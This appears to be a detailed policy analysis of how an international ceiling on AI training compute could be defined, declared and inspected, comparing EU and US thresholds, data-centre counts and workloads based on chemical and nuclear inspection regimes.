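The Commission's definition leaves out safety tests, exploratory research, failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and, in distillation, the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. The distillation exclusion would be a problem for a ceiling that used the same definition. A developer could train a parent with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and use its outputs to train a second model with nearly 10^25. Both models would be legal, though the second would benefit from almost twice the permitted compute. For someone worried about weapons uplift, this exclusion is harder to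 defend than the one for safety tests.

The guidelines also allow a margin of error that a ceiling probably could not. Developers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, so a base run reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have taken 1.04 × 10^25. The developer would have missed a notification in the EU, but under a ceiling it would have carried out a forbidden run.

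### Fine-tunes by other people

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company or person that modifies another developer's model becomes the model's legal "provider", with duties of its own, if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models the Act classes as posing systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. The test is indicative, and the guidelines are not binding. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases above the limit as exceptional.

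In the worked example, a second company that downloaded the base model and did the reinforcement learning itself would become a provider, because 4 × 10^24 FLOP is half of the original compute. The combined total would also put the model above 10^25. If the company used only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, it would still take the model over the threshold, to 1.05 × 10^25, but it would have no duties as a provider because the modification used less than a third of the original compute.

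The one-third rule compares further training with the compute used to train the original model, so the same amount of further training is more likely to meet it when the original model is small. The larger *Thomson* model used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP of further training, so its developer counts as a provider only if the original model took less than about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, shows how much the rules differ. Each token costs about 2.4 trillion operations at this size.

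| Rule | Tokens an outsider can train it on before exceeding the limit |
|---|---|
| 10^25 ceiling on cumulative compute | None |
| MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training | 41 billion |
| 10^25 ceiling on new compute alone | 4.1 trillion |
| European one-third rule (duties, no ban) | 5.2 trillion |

A fine-tune on one billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Many university groups could manage that, since 16 H100s could do it in 12 days at 15 per cent of peak speed. If the compute used to train the base model counts towards the fine-tune's total, a 10^25 ceiling would probably cover dozens of universities, even though none had trained a base model that large by mid-2025. Nobody seems to have counted these fine-tunes, and the total would grow with every large model whose developer publishes the parameters.

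Negotiators are unlikely to want to count every fine-tune. A fine-tune on a billion tokens could remove a model's safeguards, which matters for weapons risks, but it adds almost nothing to the compute used to build the model. MIRI's separate limit and the Commission's one-third rule both exempt small modifications. The Commission expects few modifications to reach its threshold for now, but more to do so as developers use more compute on them.

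### Why a low ceiling covers more hidden runs

Large developers scale their trial runs to the model they are planning. Suppose a developer plans a final run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP, just under a frontier-only ceiling of 10^27. The other run sizes below are invented but plausible.

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^27? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial at 1% of full size | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
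| Trial at 3% | 2.7 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Trial at 10% | 9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| First attempt, abandoned a third of the way through | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Final run | 9 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning, 5% of the final run | 4.5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

Epoch AI's list would show one model. A 10^25 FLOP ceiling would forbid five of the six runs, and a 10^27 FLOP ceiling would forbid none, even if it counted the reinforcement learning as part of the final run. A trial run could exceed the higher ceiling only if the developer planned a final run much larger than 10^27 FLOP.

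The computing capacity that would let the five largest developers carry out 1,300 unreleased runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year would allow only 13 runs of 10^27 FLOP. Ten per cent of that capacity would allow 130 runs a year at the smaller size, but only about one at the larger. Even one is probably an overestimate, because developers design trials to be smaller than final runs, and few final runs are anywhere near 10^27 FLOP.

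The number of hidden runs at 10^25 is probably also growing faster than the number of released models. Epoch AI observes that developers kept building data centres while training runs grew more slowly, which left them with more compute relative to each run. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it used half of them for research, it could perform 10^25 operations in less than a day and 10^27 in three months.

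## What would have to be declared, and by whom

Outsiders cannot count unreleased training runs, so states could enforce a ceiling only if developers declared their runs. Developers would also have to declare runs that stay below the ceiling, because a forbidden run looks like a legal one until it exceeds the ceiling. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Probably about 700 of the models that existed in mid-2025 fall in that range, roughly six times as many as exceed 10^24 FLOP.

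### The contents of a declaration

| Item | What inspectors learn from it |
|---|---|
| Developer and its home state | Which government has to stop an illegal run |
| Site, with the type, number and serial numbers of its chips | The most FLOP the site can perform in a day |
| Start date, end date and number format | The most FLOP the run itself could use |
| Planned FLOP, with the method of estimating it | Whether the run should stay below the ceiling |
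| Starting model, if any, and its training compute | The total under a cumulative counting rule |
| Training code and data | What kind of model the developer is building |
| Purpose | Whether an exemption applies |
| Actual FLOP at the end | Whether the developer kept to the plan |

Scher and colleagues ask for most of this. Under their draft, the report on a run must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. A separate register lists every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, with its location, the connections between its chips, and their serial numbers where available. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes a European notification as technical documentation that includes the estimated compute and how the provider calculated it.

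The declared dates and number format let an inspector check the FLOP estimate against the hardware. Suppose a developer declares a run on 500 H100s for 20 days. In 16-bit arithmetic, those chips can perform at most 8.6 × 10^23 operations in that time, so the run must stay under a 10^24 ceiling. In 8-bit arithmetic they are twice as fast and could perform 1.7 × 10^24. MIRI's draft counts the operations actually performed if that number is higher, so a run on the same chips over the same dates could exceed the ceiling.

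### Who files, and when

The draft requires each state to tell an international technical body about any run above 10^22 FLOP in its jurisdiction before the run starts. A state can do that only if its own law makes developers report to it first. As a precedent for such laws, Scher and colleagues cite the one the United States passed in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

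After the filing, inspectors representing the United States and China must be at the training site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The technical body agrees in advance on small changes that the developer may make during training, and the developer's state reports each one. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities, the body can order a pause. A state that discovers an undeclared run must halt it, and the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

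States also declare chips. Each submits a register of them within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, updates it at least every 90 days, and gives 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. Two states may therefore file on the same run. If a Swiss developer rented chips in Finland, Switzerland would report the run and Finland would list the chips. The technical body can also require site operators to declare how their chips are being used, which it could then compare with the developer's account of each run.

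The AI Act's timetable would not suit a ceiling. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes 10^25 FLOP, or after it learns that the model will, so a notice could arrive after the model had exceeded the ceiling. Developers could file before training starts, because they reserve chips for a large run well in advance. The technical body would still need a second filing when training ends, since a developer can extend a run or repeat part of it.

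Scher and colleagues also outline a less demanding first step, in which the United States and China would exchange confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential systems and notify each other before major training runs. The disclosures would cover the systems' purpose, hardware and data-centre locations. Other countries could join later using the same forms.

### Why the duty starts below the ceiling

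The first half of a run that will use 2 × 10^24 FLOP is identical to a legal run of 10^24. If developers had to declare only runs at or above the ceiling, those who obeyed it would file nothing, and inspectors who found a large run under way would have no plan to compare it with.

A reporting threshold at a tenth of the ceiling would leave ample room for measurement error. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, and even Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of only 2.2 on average. MIRI sets its threshold at 10^22 operations, a hundredth of its ceiling, for other reasons. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform that many operations, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. The technical body could also test models trained between the threshold and the ceiling, to see how much developers can achieve below the ceiling as algorithms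 improve.

Those tests matter especially to people worried about weapons. At the threefold yearly rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 in 4.2 years. Once a ceiling stops larger runs, weapons uplift would most likely appear next in a model trained just below the limit.

There seems to be no count of models between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. At least 324 models were above 10^23 by May 2025, and subtracting the 100 to 130 estimated to be above 10^24 leaves about 200 between 10^23 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues put the number above 10^24 at only 50 to 100, without explaining the figure. If they are right, there would be 30 to 50 more models between 10^23 and 10^24.

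The number of models in the lower half, from 10^22 to 10^23, has to be assumed. If it matches the number in the upper half, the whole band contains about 400 models. If it is 2.5 times as large, as in the version of the Kumar and Manning forecast that gives smaller models more compute, the total is about 700. Evidence from 2023 favours the larger figure. Kumar and Manning assign 1.36 × 10^24 FLOP to that year's models between 5 × 10^22 and 5 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for about seven of typical size. Their totals show 14 new models between 10^23 and 10^24. Small models were therefore more numerous than an even spread implies, and these figures cover only notable models.

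The largest developers averaged 2.75 models each in mid-2025. At that ratio, 700 models would mean about 250 developers, but this is only a rough guide because the ratio may not hold for small developers. The builders of EngGPT2 would need approval, as would MBZUAI for its early 65-billion-parameter model and anyone who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on more than 4.1 billion tokens. The claim about "dozens of firms, universities and states" fits this duty to declare much better than it fits the ban.

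### What the European thresholds reach

According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose under the AI Act if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, audio, images or video. Its provider must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also notify the Commission and manage large-scale risks, including chemical and biological ones.

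If the Commission learns of a high-risk model that nobody has reported to it, it may designate the model on its own initiative under Article 52, as reproduced by DATUREX. The Commission does not appear to have published the required list of such models yet, or any official number of notifications.

The number of notifying providers is probably between 10 and 20. It should be lower than the estimated 15 to 25 developers above 10^25 FLOP worldwide, because the Act does not apply to models that nobody offers in Europe. Kumar and Manning add that the Act may not cover image and video generators, which would remove Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 from the mid-2025 list. Providers also have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 compliant, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. That grace period covers almost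 all of the 33 models that Epoch AI listed.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendments that took effect a week earlier did not change the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

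The AI Office sent its first formal questions in the last week of August. It asked more than 30 companies about training data and sent questions about safety and security to providers it did not name. Mondaq reports that these providers included developers of some of the most advanced models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that providers of high-risk models had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

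None of this shows whether anyone has checked a compute figure. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter, also from November, in which three civil-society groups complain that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. A ceiling would have the same weakness, with more at stake, because under-reporting would let a developer finish a forbidden model, not just avoid some duties.

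### American thresholds at 10^26 FLOP

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

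New York's legislature passed the first version of its RAISE Act in June 2025. That version used the same compute level but covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training their largest models. It exempted accredited universities engaged in academic research. The final version replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

These laws apply to very few developers. In mid-2025, only two had models publicly estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, and five to nine have probably reached that level since. The revenue test hardly narrows the group, because OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, with its affiliates, all appear to earn more than $500 million a year.

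The federal government had a threshold at 10^26 FLOP too, but no longer does. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on training above it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, which Kumar and Manning discuss, applied export rules to "controlled models" above the same level. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw that rule.

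The executive order is the closest precedent for a threshold that follows from the weapons argument, because it required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data above 10^23 FLOP. The protein model ESM3 used ten times that much compute. The reporting threshold for general-purpose models was 10^26 FLOP.

### How many declarations a year

Developers would declare every new model above the reporting threshold. The ceiling would hardly change the number of declarations, because companies that scaled a run down to fit under the ceiling would still declare it.

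Between the end of 2023 and mid-2025, developers released about 20 models a year above 10^25 FLOP. The earlier estimates imply about 65 a year above 10^24 and 170 above 10^23. The last figure is based on the assumption that the 54 models Kumar and Manning counted above 10^23 at the end of 2023 were five-eighths of the true total, the same share as they found of 2023 releases. If each order of magnitude holds 2.5 times as many models as the one above it, developers also released about 260 a year between 10^22 and 10^23, for a total of 430 above 10^22.

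Experiments and trial runs could add far more. The five largest developers have enough research compute for about 1,300 runs of 10^25 FLOP a year, in addition to their final runs. The table assumes they spend 1 per cent of that compute on runs of the smallest size they would have to declare.

| Ceiling | Reporting from a tenth of the ceiling: new models | Reporting from a tenth: experiments | Reporting from a hundredth: new models | Reporting from a hundredth: experiments |
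|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 170 | 1,300 | 430 | 13,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 65 | 130 | 170 | 1,300 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 20 | 13 | 65 | 130 |

All of these figures are estimates. Each run would need two filings, one before it and one after. The figures for new models are based on the pace of 2024 and early 2025. Kumar and Manning expect developers to release 40 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2027, so the top rows could be about right for small models, and the bottom row could be too low by half.

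The European record suggests that the estimates for small models may be too high. AIAL found about 59 models covered by the lower European threshold by August 2026, counting both published and missing training-data summaries. That is about a third of the 170 a year estimated above 10^23 FLOP. Part of the gap must come from models not offered in Europe, and AIAL calls its analysis preliminary, but an international body might receive fewer filings than the table implies.

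The experiments are the main difficulty at 10^24. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 18,700 H100-hours at 15 per cent of peak speed and costs around $37,000 at $2 an hour, which is a routine expense for a large AI company. Thirteen thousand such runs a year would average 36 a day, and under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each one. The draft avoids some of that work by restricting research into better training methods. States that adopted a ceiling only out of fear of weapons might not accept such restrictions, in which case the experiments would continue and their developers would have to declare them.

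### Ways to reduce the load

A revenue floor is the easiest way to cut the number of developers who file. At 10^24 FLOP, a floor of $500 million in annual sales would roughly halve that number. Of the 27 developers identified above 10^24 FLOP, about 13 probably belong to groups with sales above the floor. The other 14 are six public or nonprofit institutions and eight smaller companies, probably including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Mistral and Z.ai.

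Those four developers all publish the parameters of major models, so no one could withdraw a model that turned out to help with weapons. What a model can teach a novice depends on its training, not on the developer's revenue. Revenue floors make sense in California because legislators wanted to spare start-ups the cost of compliance. In a weapons agreement, a revenue floor would exempt many of the developers whose models are hardest to control.

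Under European law, providers of open-source models may be exempt from some of the duties at the lower threshold, but the European Commission states that they must still notify it of a high-risk model. An international ceiling could include the same rule, with no exemption for open-source models within, say, a factor of ten of the limit.

Exempting narrow models is more defensible, but it matters which purposes qualify. Under European guidelines, for example, a speech-transcription model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP does not count as general-purpose because it can do only one thing well. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the passage. Weather forecasting and self-driving software could be exempted too without any obvious risk of helping people build weapons.

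Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions for medical technology, even above the ceiling, and would encourage application-specific research such as drug discovery. That is reasonable for an agreement aimed at the risks of superintelligence, since a protein model is unlikely to pose them. An agreement aimed at biological weapons would instead have to require declarations for biological models at a lower compute threshold than for other models, as Biden's executive order did. Developers would also have to declare their training data, because they could truthfully describe a pathogen model as medical technology.

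Regulators could also raise the reporting threshold. The European Commission did something similar for general-purpose models. Its working paper suggested 10^22 FLOP, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records, and its final guidelines set 10^23. On the estimates above, that change removed about 60 per cent of the new models each year. According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold too, because developers now pass it so easily. The weapons argument leaves only limited room to raise the reporting threshold. Negotiators could start the reporting band at a tenth of the ceiling instead of a hundredth, but they would lose sight of the small models that algorithmic progress makes more capable each year.

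Universities could file a shorter form without reducing safety. The technical reports for Apertus and K2-V2 already give the model's size, the amount of training data and enough detail to calculate the compute. Their developers would need an afternoon to put the same facts on one page, with the site and the dates. An inspector would need the full code and data only if the run came close to the ceiling or used biological data.

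A large developer might report its small experiments in batches, filing once a quarter for all runs below a tenth of the ceiling and listing the number of runs, their total FLOP and the size of the largest. If each run otherwise required two filings, this would reduce the five biggest companies' combined filings from 26,000 a year to 20. But a developer could hide a forbidden run in a batch. Under the table's assumptions, each of the five would report about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP of small experiments a quarter, enough to conceal three runs at twice a 10^24 ceiling. Batch reporting would therefore be safe only if inspectors could confirm on site that no group of chips had worked together long enough to reach the ceiling.

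## How many sites would need inspection

Inspectors would have to consider every site with enough chips to exceed the ceiling, even if its owner had declared no run there. In 2025, probably about 50 sites had enough chips to exceed a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, 500 to exceed 10^25 and 3,000 to exceed 10^24. These estimates are rough because the best public list of large computing clusters covers only a small part of the world's chips. A lower ceiling would also mean more work at each site, since a data centre with 100,000 chips can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours.

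### The chips needed to break each ceiling

Suppose an H100 averages 40 per cent of its peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second during training. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so in a 90-day run one chip performs

990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Dividing each ceiling by this figure gives the number of chips a developer needs. The table also shows the result if the chips average 20 or 60 per cent of peak speed. The last two columns assume 40 per cent of peak speed, a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and Scher and colleagues' 2025 purchase price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

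| Ceiling | Chips at 20% of peak | Chips at 40% | Chips at 60% | Rent for 90 days | Purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 650 | 325 | 217 | $1.4 million | $10 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6,500 | 3,250 | 2,170 | $14 million | $100 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 65,000 | 32,500 | 21,700 | $140 million | $1 billion |

Renting chips for a 10^24 FLOP run costs $2.8 million if they run at 20 per cent of peak speed and $0.9 million at 60 per cent. A small company or a research consortium could afford even the higher figure. Developers that rent chips have no site of their own, so inspectors would need to visit cloud providers' data centres as well as those that developers own.

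The 90-day limit is a convention, and a developer could use fewer chips for longer. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 80 chips training in 16-bit arithmetic for a year would reach 10^24 FLOP, 800 would reach 10^25 and 8,000 would reach 10^26. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would halve the number of chips needed under MIRI's counting rule. The smallest site worth inspecting therefore depends on how often inspectors come. To complete a 16-bit run of 10^24 FLOP between two visits, a site would need at least 325 chips if the visits were 90 days apart, but only 80 if they were a year apart.

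### Clusters by size, country and owner

Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* database lists more than 500 clusters, which are groups of AI chips connected to work together. It gives each cluster's size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The table counts clusters that already existed when Epoch AI last updated its list, in mid-2025. It leaves out an earlier phase of xAI's Colossus cluster, which the database lists separately, and a Tesla entry that Epoch AI considers unlikely to be a real single cluster.

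| Size in H100-equivalents | Existing clusters | By country | By owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,500 or more | 7 | United States 7 | companies 6, government 1, universities 0 |
| 16,000 or more | 19 | United States 13, China 4, Germany 1, Norway 1 | companies 15, public laboratories 2, public-private 1, not recorded 1, universities 0 |

The lower row matters for a ceiling at 10^26 FLOP because 16,000 chips would reach it in about six months. The six companies in the upper row are xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Tesla and the cloud provider CoreWeave. The seventh cluster is El Capitan, a supercomputer with more than 44,000 AMD chips at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Its operators use it for scientific computing, but it has enough chips for a 10^26 run. Inspectors would therefore have to ask for access to a weapons laboratory or accept an exception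 for one of the world's largest computers.

No university owns a cluster in either row. The second row includes a public research centre, the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, and such centres would be more common at smaller sizes. The Swiss supercomputing centre that hosted the Apertus project would be one of them, since it could exceed a 10^25 FLOP ceiling in under five months. A cluster of 325 chips is 41 servers of the usual eight-chip design. If inspections covered clusters that small, the list of sites would certainly include universities, although nobody seems to have counted them.

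Epoch AI estimates that its database, which it has since retired, covered 10 to 20 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in March 2025. It publishes Chinese clusters without names or links and rounds their sizes to one significant figure. According to its documentation, 97 per cent of 482 records give a country but only 59 per cent name an owner. For seven of the 19 clusters in the table, Epoch AI either knows that the chips are not in one cluster or is unsure whether they are. It nevertheless believes that the distribution is broadly representative. The United States had about three-quarters of total performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent.

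The counts of the largest clusters allow a rough estimate of the number of smaller ones. The database has three existing clusters of at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, seven of at least 32,500 and 19 of at least 16,000, so the count is roughly inversely proportional to the size threshold. If that pattern continued, there would be about 70 clusters above 3,250 H100-equivalents and about 700 above 325. The database has too few entries to include 700 such clusters, so either Epoch AI missed many small clusters or fewer exist than the pattern implies.

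Correcting for coverage of 10 to 20 per cent means multiplying by five to ten, which gives 35 to 70 clusters worldwide above 32,500 H100-equivalents and 350 to 700 above 3,250. Extending this pattern to clusters above 325 would give 3,500 to 7,000, but the database seems to have too few records for that. If 400 of its records were existing clusters above 325, the corrected range would be 2,000 to 4,000. Round figures of 50, 500 and 3,000 for the three sizes are good enough for planning an inspectorate's workload, though they are estimates rather than counts.

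Together, these figures imply a total of about 9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading AI developers suggest that the world had more than 12 million at the end of 2025, and it must have had far fewer in March 2025. The figures above are therefore probably too high for early 2025 and too low for late 2026.

The number of the largest sites is rising fast. The database lists 33 planned sites of at least 32,500 H100-equivalents, excluding entries Epoch AI considers unlikely and counting phases at the same location as one site. They are in at least nine countries: the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France, India, the United Kingdom, Finland and Malaysia. Five of the 33 are "AI gigafactories" that the EU plans to build, but it had not yet chosen their locations. Each will have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to a policy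 brief by the think tank interface, and a €20 billion fund will pay about a third of the capital cost.

Some of these plans will fail, but others have already been exceeded. The database lists the New Carlisle site in Indiana as a plan for about 130,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI now puts it at about 700,000, with a capital cost of $35 billion. In the 2025 data, a 10^26 ceiling would have involved large sites in only one country, but it would soon involve perhaps ten countries.

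### MIRI's limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites

MIRI's draft treaty requires every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a facility that the state has declared and that inspectors can monitor, whether or not the group could break the ceiling in 90 days. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the connection between servers is faster than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owner has networked them to work on the same task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are enough to trigger the rule.

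Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed perform 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second. They would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

MIRI's estimate of two years assumes faster arithmetic and fuller use of the chips. On either estimate, a developer with 16 unmonitored chips would probably give up or buy more. The rule is less effective at limiting further training of existing models, for which MIRI sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen chips would reach that limit in six months, or in 73 days under MIRI's assumptions.

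The limit on unmonitored chips suits a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Under a 10^25 ceiling, negotiators could allow 160 chips outside monitored sites, and a violator would still need five years to complete a forbidden run. Under a 10^26 ceiling, they could allow 1,600 with the same delay. A higher ceiling would therefore exempt most small clusters from monitoring, including nearly all of those in university departments. Someone worried about weapons might still prefer the stricter limit, because algorithmic progress lets unmonitored chips produce more capable models each year.

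### Finding the chips and keeping them in view

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find sites with 100,000 chips, from their size and electricity use, and probably those with 10,000. They consider it unclear whether agencies could find sites with 1,000 chips, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. By these judgements, a lower ceiling would make it harder to find every site that could break it. Any site that could perform a 10^26 run in 90 days is in the range they consider easy to find. A site with the 3,250 chips needed to perform a 10^25 run in the same time is on the edge of that range, and a site with the 325 chips needed for 10^24 could go unnoticed.

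States would have to find the smaller sites themselves, using their own laws. Scher and colleagues suggest compulsory reporting of clusters, sales records from chip distributors, interviews with data-centre technicians and police investigations where officials suspect smuggling. International inspectors would accompany the domestic authorities. The draft would also protect whistleblowers, who might be the best source of information on a cluster of a few hundred chips.

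Each state would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find its clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres can stay where they are, under the same owners. Smaller groups of chips may have to move into a larger data centre, and their owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. An inspection team should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If a state has too many facilities to monitor, the agreement's technical body can require it to consolidate them further.

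Moving the chips into fewer sites could greatly reduce the inspectors' work. The estimates above imply about 2,500 clusters of between 325 and 3,250 H100-equivalents. At an average of 800 each, they would total 2 million, which would fit in 20 sites of 100,000. But 2,500 owners would have to give up physical control of their hardware, and some would have good reasons to refuse, such as confidential patient data or military work. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government could take private property for public use if it paid compensation.

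To keep the problem from growing, the draft would also have inspectors follow new chips from the factory until someone installs them at a declared site. This is practical because few companies make advanced chips. The technical body would approve every transfer and could send inspectors to watch it. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and use them elsewhere. Outside declared sites, states would make reasonable efforts to watch for people combining loose chips into larger clusters.

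A party that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, which the draft treaty borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft treaty's Executive Council would have to approve the request by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, which seems to let either government block an inspection on its own territory.

Inspectors would need to be on site, at least at first. MIRI's draft gives them continuing physical access to the chips, because current chips don't allow secure remote verification of what they are doing. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that developing chips that do would take two to five years, and say they know of little progress since then. Until such chips exist, the effort required depends mainly on the number of sites.

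### What chemical and nuclear inspectors manage now

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the nearest precedent for inspecting an industry that is mostly private and mostly harmless. Its members must identify and declare specific activities and facilities in their chemical industries (UNIDIR, 2026). They have declared several thousand plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects a selection each year, in four tiers. OPCW (2025) reports the number of inspections in 2024 and the inspector-days they took, where an inspector-day is one person's work for one day.

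| Tier | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days | Days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and close relatives, with hardly any peaceful use | 11 | 229 | 21 |
| Schedule 2: precursors and toxic chemicals with limited commercial use | 42 | 755 | 18 |
| Schedule 3: dangerous chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | 10 | 98 | 10 |
| Other plants that make organic chemicals | 137 | 1,141 | 8 |
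| Total | 200 | 2,223 | 11 |

The OPCW spends more time on each site in the more dangerous tiers. It chooses sites in the two lower tiers partly at random, giving weight to the risk a plant poses and to geographical balance. Under the convention, the number of plants inspectors may visit in those two tiers in any one country each year is three plus 5 per cent of the plants the country has declared there, up to a maximum of 20.

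This limit would make little sense for data centres. If the United States had three-quarters of 500 sites, matching its share of the world's cluster performance, inspectors could visit only 20 of its 375 sites a year. A cap for each country hampers chemical inspections less because the chemical industry is spread much more evenly across the world than AI chips are.

The figure of two hundred inspections a year is also political. It was the target the OPCW had to meet in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In its latest budget, OPCW (2025) approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India welcomed the budget in *Agenda Item 13* (2025), its statement to the OPCW's annual conference, but objected that 241 had been the established number before the pandemic. The verification budget for 2026 is €33.2 million, and 32 member states were behind with their payments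 when the conference adopted it. The treaty has 193 members and has been in force for almost three decades, but its routine inspections have not yet returned to the pre-pandemic level.

Members have also been reluctant to use challenge inspections, the convention's strongest power, and no state requested one in 2024. MIRI's plan relies on such inspections to find hidden chips, so a similar reluctance would leave only routine visits and informers to detect small clusters.

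Nuclear safeguards involve fewer sites and more frequent visits. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. In recent years the agency has reported roughly 3,000 visits and 14,000 days in the field a year, on a safeguards budget of about €150 million. It also relies on seals and cameras, which work because inspectors can weigh nuclear material and lock it away.

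The IAEA's method of deciding how often to visit is more useful for AI than the OPCW's. It starts from how fast a state could turn the material into a weapon. The agency aims to detect a diversion within a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. The equivalent for a data centre is the time its chips need to reach the ceiling, shown here for chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed.

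| Chips at the site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 325 | 90 days | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 3,250 | 9 days | 90 days | 2.5 years |
| 32,500 | 22 hours | 9 days | 90 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Periodic visits cannot enforce a 10^24 FLOP ceiling at a large data centre. If inspectors visited a site with 100,000 chips every month, it could complete about 100 forbidden runs between visits. Inspectors would need either a permanent presence or equipment that recorded what every group of chips was doing. Under a 10^26 FLOP ceiling, monthly visits to the same site would be nearly enough.

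### Inspector-days for three ceilings

The table compares two policies for how many inspectors to send and how often, using the estimates of 50, 500 and 3,000 sites. In the first, inspectors visit every site once a quarter and spend 11 inspector-days there, the OPCW's average in 2024. In the second, two inspectors are always present at any site large enough to reach the ceiling within nine days, and inspectors visit the other sites quarterly. Two is the minimum because MIRI's draft requires one American and one Chinese inspector.

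If the number of sites is inversely proportional to their size, about 5 sites would need resident inspectors under a 10^26 FLOP ceiling, 50 under 10^25 and 500 under 10^24.

| Ceiling | Sites | Inspector-days a year, quarterly visits only | Inspector-days a year, with resident inspectors | Full-time inspectors for the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3,000 | 133,000 | 476,000 | about 2,400 |
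| 10^25 FLOP | 500 | 22,000 | 57,000 | about 280 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 50 | 2,200 | 5,700 | about 30 |

The last column assumes that each inspector spends 200 days a year on site, which is a high estimate. At 10^26 FLOP, the first policy would take as much effort as the OPCW's industry inspections did in 2024, and the second would take less than half of the IAEA's days in the field. The second policy would need about four times the IAEA's effort at 10^25 and more than 30 times at 10^24. No international inspectorate has ever been close to that size.

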